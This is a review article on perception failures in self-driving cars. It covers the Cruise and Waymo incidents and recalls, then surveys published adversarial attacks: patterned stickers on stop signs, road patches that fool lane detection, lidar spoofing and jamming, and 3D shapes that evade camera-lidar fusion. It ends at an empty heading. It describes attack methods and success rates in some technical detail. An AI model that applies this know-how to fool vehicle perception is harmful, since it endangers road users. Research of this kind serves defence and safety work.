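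Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed about 6.5 metres ahead. But it also concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the first finding, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last chance to brake. Exponent allowed a human driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan hitting her and the taxi reaching her.

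Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi should have recognised the danger earlier. It had recorded a pedestrian stopped in traffic and then hit by a car one lane away, but when tracking failed it behaved as though it had no record of her. He also points out that the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. That prediction was correct and perception was working, so this second criticism concerns how the taxi drove near a person it had detected. Exponent also listed the taxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

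The dragging had a different cause. The taxi's collision detection system used the most recent tracking data to determine where the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could register only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software concluded that the collision was on the side. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but it responded to this supposed side collision by pulling over. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with the woman underneath and reached about 12 km/h.

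A mapping error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the lane's edge was mislabelled in the map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which put the system into a restricted mode. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. A camera on the left side had recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them.

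In the Tempe crash, the changing labels mattered because they erased the pedestrian's tracking history. Exponent explains that label changes did not affect the pull-over in San Francisco, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error that mattered there was the software's incorrect position for the woman.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the software in 950 driving systems and locates the defect in the collision detection system. "Defect" is a legal term here and does not imply that anything was broken. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects. Cruise reported that its software update would have kept the taxi stationary after the collision. The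 update did not address how the taxi drove around pedestrians before the collision, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was also investigating after reports of two crashes and two crosswalk incidents.

Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation and accused the company of failing to tell regulators about the dragging.

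### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the bus's side. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta. The car stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been other such incidents, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week.

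In a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo initially said that its car had approached the stopped school bus from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, even a perfect detector could not have found them in the images. The car could still have waited, because a stopped school bus is a reason for caution even when its signals are out of view.

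Two months later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gave a different explanation for a larger group of incidents. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could move off again too early. It attributed this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. By this account, the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but the software made errors in prediction and in choosing whether to wait or clear the road.

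The August release may not explain every case. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before the release must have had another cause.

Waymo finished installing the new software in November 2025, but violations continued. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this sequence but does not yet give a probable cause. The software had evidently not identified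 the bus and its signals with enough certainty to act alone, and the remote assistant then made the decisive error.

By late January the Austin school district had counted 23 violations. Most of the incidents had occurred after the update, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as replying that it had received no citations since March. The regulator also wants to know what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Hidden signals, a wrong prediction or a remote assistant's mistake could each lead a car to pass a school bus illegally, so bus camera footage cannot show whether perception was at fault.

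On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. Waymo says that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h. It also says, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. If Waymo's account is correct, perception worked, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at that hour. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

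In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to NHTSA, the software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone". Based on this description, the software could have missed the cones and signs, or detected them and still planned a path through the closure.

### Deliberate attacks in accident records

Investigators of the Tempe, Mountain View and San Francisco crashes did not list an object designed to cause a perception error, such as a patterned sticker, among the causes, and the causes they identified explain the crashes without one. Three crashes are too few to show whether anyone has caused a crash this way elsewhere.

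Even a large collection of accident reports would be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because the driving log records which label the software assigned but not what in the image led to it. The Tempe timeline, for example, does not include the reason for any particular switch between "vehicle" and "other". A sticker on a stop sign and low sun could each cause a misreading without damaging the car. To tell them apart, investigators would need the stored camera images, and ideally they would inspect the sign before anybody removed the sticker.

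In their recall reports, Cruise and Waymo each described what their software did wrong, but neither filled in the entry for the cause, and the form has no separate entry for outside interference. Outsiders can't easily check the technical evidence, because large parts of the description of the perception system are blacked out in the public version of Exponent's analysis.

Investigators might also never hear of many successful attacks. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction harms nobody and may not draw a complaint. Austin's violations were discovered because the school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but most stop signs have no such camera.

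Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 other crashes and incidents involving test vehicles in autonomous mode, including two in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. A test car's cameras may well record someone attacking the car, but not someone who put a sticker on a sign the night before.

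## What makes an object adversarial, and the stop-sign experiments

Most of the evidence about patterned stickers comes from experiments in which researchers design an object, film it and count how often a neural network makes a mistake. The results depend heavily on which network they attack, how much they know about it and how many positions they film the object from.

### From altered images to altered objects

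An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Suppose a network *f* assigns the correct label *y* to an image *x*. The attacker looks for an image *x*′ close to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*. The attack is "untargeted" if any wrong label will do, and "targeted" if the attacker wants a particular one, such as a speed limit. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the changes as imperceptible to human eyes, which is true of many attacks on digital images, where the attacker can shift each pixel by a tiny amount.

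A physical adversarial example is a real object, marking or light pattern designed to make a perception model err when its sensors observe it. It can't be arbitrarily faint, because the camera has to record it. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) therefore allowed easily visible alterations to a stop sign, as long as a person would still recognise the sign.

### The optimisation problem

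Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, treat the search for such a pattern as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified form, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + NPS(*M*·*δ*) + E[*J*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *M*·*δ*)), *y*\*)]

The first term limits how much of the sign changes and how visibly. *M* is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to certain parts of the sign. The bars ‖ ‖ measure the size of the change, and *λ* sets how heavily size counts against the design. A larger *λ* makes the pattern fainter but usually less effective. The area covered also affects how well the pattern works. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested digital stickers of different sizes on a stop sign, with 10,000 random views for each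 size. The stickers worked in about 90 per cent of views when they covered a fifth of the sign and about 97 per cent when they covered a quarter.

The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a screen can show but a printer cannot mix. For each colour in the design, the distances from that colour to every colour on a list of printable ones are multiplied together, and the score is the sum of these products. A colour on the list adds no penalty because one of its distances is zero, which makes its product zero. Even printable colours come out slightly wrong on paper, which is one reason a pattern that works on a screen may fail on a sign.

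The third term measures how well the attack works. The function *t* turns the design into the picture a camera would take under one set of conditions, such as from 20 metres away, slightly to the left, in dull light. *J* measures how far the network's output is from *y*\*, the wrong label the attacker wants, and E averages the result over many conditions. For an untargeted attack, this term instead rewards any departure from the correct label.

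Without the average, the search tends to find a pattern that works from only one position. Suppose one pattern always fools the network at 10 metres but never at 20, 30, 40 or 50, while another fools it 70 per cent of the time at each of the five distances. A search that considers only the 10-metre view would choose the first, although its average success is 20 per cent. A search over all five distances, which a car's camera passes through within seconds, would choose the second.

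Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), calling it "expectation over transformation". They tested it on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, with surface patterns meant to make a classifier label them "rifle" and "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and identified it correctly in 10. It correctly classified unaltered prints of the same objects.

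A pattern that must work over a wider range of views generally has to be more conspicuous. The averaging also covers only the views that the designer included. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion of a sign seen from a very steep angle, and their patterns failed at 60 degrees. Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs because they expected simulation to miss some physical effects.

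### Threat models

Saying that someone can fool a detector means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want to hide a real object, change its label or make the detector report an object that is not there. These goals correspond to the missed objects, wrong classes and ghosts that also occur by chance.

How much an attacker knows about the network makes a large difference to the attack. A "white-box" attacker has the network's structure and all its trained numbers, which a "black-box" attacker lacks, and can use them to calculate how each small change to the pattern would affect the output. The main stop-sign experiments assume white-box knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's network, and that defenders need to know what the strongest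 attacker could do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems probably do not use a ready-made public detector like the one they attacked.

An attacker's access determines what they can alter. Changing an image's pixels after the camera has recorded it requires control of the car's data, but anyone who can reach a road sign can put a sticker on it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) also describes attacks that use light, and attacks that involve placing a translucent sticker on the camera, which requires brief access to the car.

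How much an object needs to be concealed depends on how long it must stay in place and who might remove it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of their stickers like graffiti because people are used to ignoring it. Hiding a pattern on a road sign is still hard. The survey points out that additions stand out on a sign's plain, uniform surface, and that attacks on detectors need large changes.

### Covered signs, blinded cameras and altered software

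Several cruder acts can also stop a car from reading a sign. They differ in where the information is lost:

| Act | Can a person at the roadside read the sign? | Can a person read it in the recorded image? | Does the car's software run as built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an adversarial sticker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covering the sign | No | No | Yes |
| Blinding the camera with a bright light | Yes | No | Yes |
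| Breaking into the car's software | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder alters the image | No |

An adversarial sticker exploits the network's brittleness, whereas blinding a camera has an effect similar to overexposure from low sun. These two kinds of attack can overlap. A translucent sticker on the lens interferes with the camera, but its pattern may be designed for a particular network. A sticker that covers most of a sign may work partly because it hides the lettering. Experimenters can compare it with a plain sticker of the same size to separate the effect of hiding the lettering from the effect of the pattern.

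*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that an attacker has little reason to design an adversarial pattern for a stop sign when it is much easier to cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with missing ones. This is a good argument against treating stickers as the main danger at junctions. It is weaker if the attacker wants the sign to look normal to human drivers, who would notice a bag and might report it.

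### The dispute over moving cars

By 2017 researchers had shown that a network could still misread an adversarial image that had been printed and photographed at close range. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. A pattern might fool the detector from a few positions, but the car could take a majority vote over all its frames and still stop.

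In one experiment, researchers altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used single-stage detector, detected 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered with the most effective method. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28 and 27 per cent, so the attack had almost no effect, but this comparison is weak because YOLO was already missing 72 per cent of the unaltered signs.

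Greater distance did not always help the detector, as one set of patterns, designed against a sign classifier, worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47 per cent of the signs with these patterns and 67 per cent of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 7 per cent and 30 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier for the camera to record from a distance.

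They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. The detector rarely went wrong. In one run, it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. However, none of the three methods averaged over views, so the experiments showed that existing patterns were fragile but not whether someone could design a sturdier one, a question Lu and colleagues raised themselves.

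Eykholt and colleagues then produced patterns that worked over a wide range of views, but they attacked classifiers rather than detectors. A classifier labels a picture that one sign nearly fills, while a detector must also find the sign in the whole scene. The first classifier was trained on 17 common types of American sign and labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The second was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and labelled 95.7 per cent correctly.

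The researchers photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The first classifier read a full-size poster as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 cases. It did the same with a real sign bearing black and white stickers, but made the intended error in only 10 cases when the stickers resembled graffiti. The second classifier read a sign with stickers as "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 cases. Some successes were narrow. From 1.5 metres at 45 degrees, the first classifier assigned a confidence of 0.37 to "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 to "Stop".

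Eykholt and colleagues ran a road test in which they filmed the signs from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 32 km/h, then classified every tenth frame. The first classifier read an unaltered sign correctly throughout, but the poster fooled it in every sampled frame and the black and white stickers fooled it in 84.8 per cent. Stickers designed for the second classifier fooled it in 87.5 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues do not report the total number of frames behind these percentages.

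In all these tests, the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand before giving it to the classifier. With less exact, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label in 70 per cent of cases on the first classifier and 60 per cent on the second. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90 and 100 per cent.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) centered their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, on the cropping. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower region-proposal detector, on the pictures and videos from Eykholt and colleagues' experiments. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures and found those in the videos about as well as real signs. Lu and colleagues thought the result so clear that they ran no significance tests.

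They gave several reasons why a detector might be harder to fool than a classifier. A classifier receives a neat crop resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own boxes, which rarely fit exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. It also uses the sign's surroundings and usually has more pixels.

Lu and colleagues were right that success against a classifier is little evidence about a car that uses a detector. But Eykholt and colleagues had designed their patterns for classifiers and said so. The videos showed that those patterns did not carry over to detectors, but did not show that detectors resist attack. Lu and colleagues made the same distinction, claiming only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector.

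Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) themselves reported physical objects that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, although these needed large changes. Chen and colleagues objected that one of the altered stop signs had so little contrast with its background that even people would find it hard to see. If so, the alteration may have worked partly by hiding the sign, much as covering it would.

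### Patterns designed for detectors

YOLO v2, a later version of the detector, divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign's score below the detection threshold in every box. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) therefore changed the third term of their formula to the highest stop-sign score in any box. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the average.

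The researchers designed the patterns using YOLO v2. They filmed the altered signs while approaching from about nine metres away, then ran the videos through both YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
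| Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign with stickers in most frames, so a majority vote across frames would have missed it too. But it did detect the sign in 84 frames, and a tracker that needs only a few detections to start a track might have registered it.

Chen and colleagues came closer to hiding the sign throughout an approach. They had white-box knowledge of the detector they attacked, Faster R-CNN, and changed only the red part of the sign, leaving the lettering intact. In a car park, they placed an altered sign next to a real one and drove slowly towards the pair from about 60 metres away. In the first run, the detector recognised the altered sign in one of 405 frames, reported a person in 190 and reported nothing in the other 214. In runs of 445 and 367 frames with two other patterns,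 it never recognised the altered sign. It recognised the real sign in every frame of all three runs.

The objection about distance did not hold in these runs, which used one detector at speeds of 8 to 24 km/h. Neither a majority vote nor a tracker could recover a sign detected in only one of 405 frames. But the patterns were conspicuous, and fainter ones worked much less well. In still photographs from 15 indoor positions, the strong "person" pattern prevented a correct reading in 14 and the faint version in 2.

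Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres with stickers covering 20 to 25 per cent of a real stop sign. Against YOLO v3, the stickers succeeded in an average of 89 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres. The average dropped to 70 per cent between 10 and 15 metres because the detector performs better at close range. This pattern helps the attacker, since a car that first recognises the sign at 10 metres may be unable to stop in time. When the camera approached the sign head-on, the average over all distances was only 60 per cent.

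Their success rate also depended on which views they simulated. When they averaged over random backgrounds, the head-on success rate was 31 per cent. It rose to 53 per cent when they used backgrounds in which stop signs normally appear and matched the sign's size and angle to the scene. They then made the pattern disrupt the network's intermediate calculations as well as its final output, which raised the rate to 60 per cent.

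Similar methods can create a false stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs there in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. A 60-centimetre poster by Zhao and colleagues succeeded in over 98 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

All these figures are for a detector running on recorded video, not connected to a planner or brakes. Later work, such as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), tested adversarial signs on a production car.

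### Transfer to other models

A pattern transfers if it was designed to fool one network and also fools another. Transfer matters because an attacker who cannot inspect a car's network might design a pattern on a public one instead. Patterns can transfer when networks share weaknesses, for instance because they were trained on similar images. A pattern that relies on details specific to one network will probably fail on others.

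The early results vary widely. In Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor test, stickers designed using YOLO v2 hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9 per cent of frames. Even that figure may overstate the attack's success, because the Faster R-CNN program they used has a high default confidence threshold of 80 per cent for reporting an object.

Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photographs through seven other detectors. Six still found the sign with the untargeted pattern in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. The "person" pattern hid the sign from one detector in 14 photographs and from another in none. All these detectors had learned from the same public image collection, so the successful transfers are weak evidence that the patterns would work on a carmaker's detector trained on other data.

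Zhao and colleagues had better results with patterns designed on Faster R-CNN. These succeeded in over 90 per cent of frames indoors on almost all the other detectors, and in 58 to 78 per cent outdoors. SSD is poor at finding small objects and could not reliably detect even an ordinary sign from much further than about 12.5 metres, so they tested it only on the part of each video filmed within that distance.

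A newer approach is to design one pattern on several models at once, so that it relies less on the peculiarities of any one model. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed a patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each model during the search. They then added the patch digitally to objects in two public image collections and tested YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD on the altered images. They had not used SSD to design the patch, so only the SSD results measure transfer to an unseen model.

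Zhu and colleagues scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. On the larger collection, SSD scored 52.1 with a plain white patch over the objects and 32.1 with the designed patch. The white patch also hides part of each object, so the 20-point difference comes from the pattern. SSD scored 37.5 with an earlier patch designed on YOLOv5 alone, so the joint method improved the attack by about five points. When SSD was included among the design models, its score fell to between 21.0 and 30.7, depending on the combination, so not knowing the target model weakened the attack by about 1 to 11 points.

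These scores are averages over many kinds of object, so they do not measure how often a detector would miss a stop sign. Zhu and colleagues also tested the patch in a driving simulator and put printed copies on real vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates in the physical tests as high, but they provide only example pictures as support and do not report the rates or the number of trials.

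## Attacks on lane detection, lidar, sensor fusion and vision-language models

Besides reading signs, an autonomous car finds its lane, measures distances, combines the output of its sensors and, in some newer designs, uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene. Researchers have attacked all of these functions, mostly in tests on open-source driving software or general-purpose AI models. Of the experiments described here, only Tencent's test of a Tesla attacked a driving system that a carmaker had built into its own cars.

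### Lane detection

Lane centering is a Level 2 feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A network finds the lane lines in the front camera's image. A controller then plots a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The car steers towards that angle, but no faster than a fixed limit. If the network wrongly detects lines bending left in a straight lane, the path also bends left and the car drives out of the lane.

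In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, a single bad camera frame has little effect on the car's path because the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next frame. Even if one frame produced a command to steer by 90 degrees, a car travelling at 72 km/h would drift by only about 0.3 millimetres. An attack on steering therefore has to work in many frames in a row. The attack also changes the camera's position as the car drifts, so the attacker has to design for the resulting views.

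In 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, put white stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot followed them as if they were a lane line. Sato and colleagues object that this stretch of road had no lane lines, so it was outside the conditions for which lane centering is designed. They tested a stronger version of the attack on roads with lane lines by drawing solid white lines across the lane in recorded images. Lines within a 12-metre stretch made the car leave its lane in 2.5 per cent of cases, and lines within a 36-metre stretch did so in about 54 per cent. Tencent's stickers covered less than 5 metres, which suggests that a few stickers would rarely mislead a car on a marked road. However, Sato and colleagues tested openpilot, the open-source highway system, and not Autopilot.

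Their own attack uses a printed sheet that looks like a dirty road repair. It reproduces the real lane lines exactly and adds grey stains that are always darker than the lines. They assumed white-box knowledge of openpilot and simulated how the car would move in response to each version of the pattern, to work out what the camera would see next. With this simulation, a 12-metre patch succeeded in 66 per cent of cases. It never succeeded when they instead averaged over random views, much as the stop-sign researchers had done.

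They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. On a motorway that meant drifting 0.735 metres to the side. They tested the attack in four ways:

| Test | How the patch was present | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Added to the images digitally | A calculated model of the car | The car left its lane in 97.5 to 100% of scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
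| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Printed on paper | Nothing; the camera was on a tripod | openpilot ordered 24.5 degrees of left steering, against 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Added to the virtual road | A simulated Toyota | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h | Not present; the researchers fed in the lane errors it had caused in simulation | A real car | The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

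The Camry's other safety features did little to help. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same faulty lane detection. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota allows it to brake only when a collision is almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a concrete barrier might have triggered the brakes.

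No real car drove over a real patch in these tests, because the researchers had no private test track and did not want to put a patch on a public road. The tests with the paper model covered printing, lighting and camera effects, and those with the Camry covered steering and braking, so together they provide evidence for most steps of the attack. It is less certain how far the attack applies to other products. Patterns designed for one version of openpilot's lane network worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average, and Sato and colleagues say they do not know whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems are vulnerable.

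To test whether drivers would notice the patch, Sato and colleagues asked 100 people when they would take over from the car. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15 per cent would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, and a clean road patch worried people about as much.

### False and missing lidar points

A basic lidar times its echoes without checking whether the light it receives is its own, so an attacker can create false points by shining a laser of the same wavelength at it. A pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an echo from 10 metres away. If the pulse arrives 10 nanoseconds later, the false point appears 1.5 metres farther away.

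An attacker who waits for each lidar pulse before replying can only create false points at least as far away as the attacking laser. To create nearer ones, the attacker has to predict the pulse and fire before it arrives. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) did this with a light detector that picked up the lidar's pulses and a delay circuit that timed the attack for the following cycles. The equipment could place false points across 8 degrees of the horizontal view of a Velodyne VLP-16, an early rotating lidar. According to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), the attack made Baidu's Apollo report an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported up to 200 reliable false points on the same sensor and dropped the assumption that the attacker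 knows the detection network. It also notes that a false obstacle could stop a car waiting at traffic lights from moving off.

Attackers can also hide real objects from lidar. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker's laser fires much faster than the lidar, so nearly every measurement picks up a false return. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as almost random noise. A pedestrian or car still reflects light, but the sensor no longer records a cluster of points in its shape.

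Guesmi and Shafique list two features of newer lidar sensors that make false points harder to produce. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot easily predict the next one. Fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognisable pattern, so the receiver can reject light that lacks it. Timing randomisation should be less effective against a removal attack, which floods the receiver and does not need precise timing.

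*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive removal attack that can work against lidars with fingerprinting, and a system that tracks an approaching vehicle and keeps the laser pointed at its sensor. The researchers also tried the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, at night on a closed private road. They limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. The vehicle carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, which Guesmi and Shafique class as a first-generation sensor.

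Researchers disagree about how practical laser attacks on lidar are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that they are hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because the attacker has to aim precisely, match the lidar's timing and keep the beam on the sensor. It says jamming is easier but can usually be detected from a sudden change in point density. The paper proposes a rival method, malware hidden inside the lidar and activated by a remote signal, so its authors have some reason to stress the drawbacks of external lasers. Automatic aiming weakens the objection about moving targets, and a removal attack needs less exact timing, but the attacker still needs a clear line of sight to the sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes attacks that instead use electromagnetic interference to disturb the lidar's receiving circuit or beam-steering parts.

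False points from a removal attack are difficult to filter out of the sensor's point cloud because they look statistically the same as real ones. *Neural Reconstruction* cites earlier research in which no available countermeasure reliably prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. It proposes working from the full waveform, the light signal that the receiver recorded before the sensor reduced it to points.

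Some attacks target localization by adding enough false points to a lidar scan that the software matches it to the wrong place on the map or in its earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable this matching is, which lets an attacker target where the alignment is weakest. It reports position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with three widely used algorithms. The real-world demonstration used a lidar-equipped robot, not a car.

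The earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in such places by changing the shape and position of the false points over time. The paper also describes a fairly simple defence, in which the vehicle compares the movement implied by the lidar with the movement recorded by inertial sensors. These sensors measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on light. The paper reports that the comparison detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting position error.

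According to Zhang and colleagues, a successful removal attack causes a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous, the hidden object is close and the fusion software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors.

### One shape that misleads camera and lidar

Engineers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence because an attack on one sensor leaves the others working. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects the lidar, and a laser attack targets the lidar, not the camera's detector. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single object that would defeat both. They altered its shape, because a dent moves the lidar's points and also changes the shading and outline in the camera image. Researchers had already shown that shape alone could mislead lidar. The 2021 survey reports that an object placed on a car's roof hid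 the whole car from lidar detection 80 per cent of the time.

Cao and colleagues started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface slightly. They simulated the camera image and point cloud that each new shape would produce, then searched for one that both detection networks would miss. Lidar software usually groups points into small cells, and a point is either in a cell or outside it, so moving a corner slightly may have no effect. The search then can't determine which direction to move the corner, so they replaced the sharp cell boundaries with a smooth approximation during the search. The result looks like a slightly worn or broken cone.

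The attack assumes white-box knowledge of the fusion software. Cao and colleagues tested it on Apollo and Autoware.AI, using three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenes for each. The altered objects escaped detection in more than 91 per cent of cases. Objects designed for one fusion program also worked on another about 75 per cent of the time.

They then 3D-printed the objects. In a test with a car-mounted lidar, the lidar software missed the object in 107 of 108 frames. They tested both sensors together only in miniature, where the system missed the object at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 randomly chosen positions. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal cone.

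These results show that using two kinds of sensor does not guarantee that one of them will be right. They are weaker evidence about cars with a third kind, because the fusion software combined only cameras and lidar. Cao and colleagues accept that a separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound might still respond, but say that such brakes failed to prevent crashes 60 per cent of the time in one study of popular cars, and that a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind. The harm from a crash would depend on the object, as a hollow plastic cone is much less dangerous than a heavy one.

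A later paper, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, lists three limits of adversarial objects: they must be placed in the scene, they affect a small area and they depend on particular networks. But later analysis by Zhang and colleagues implies that an attacker may not need to deceive both sensors. If the software trusts the lidar whenever the two disagree, misleading the lidar is enough.

### Ghost cars from a flat poster

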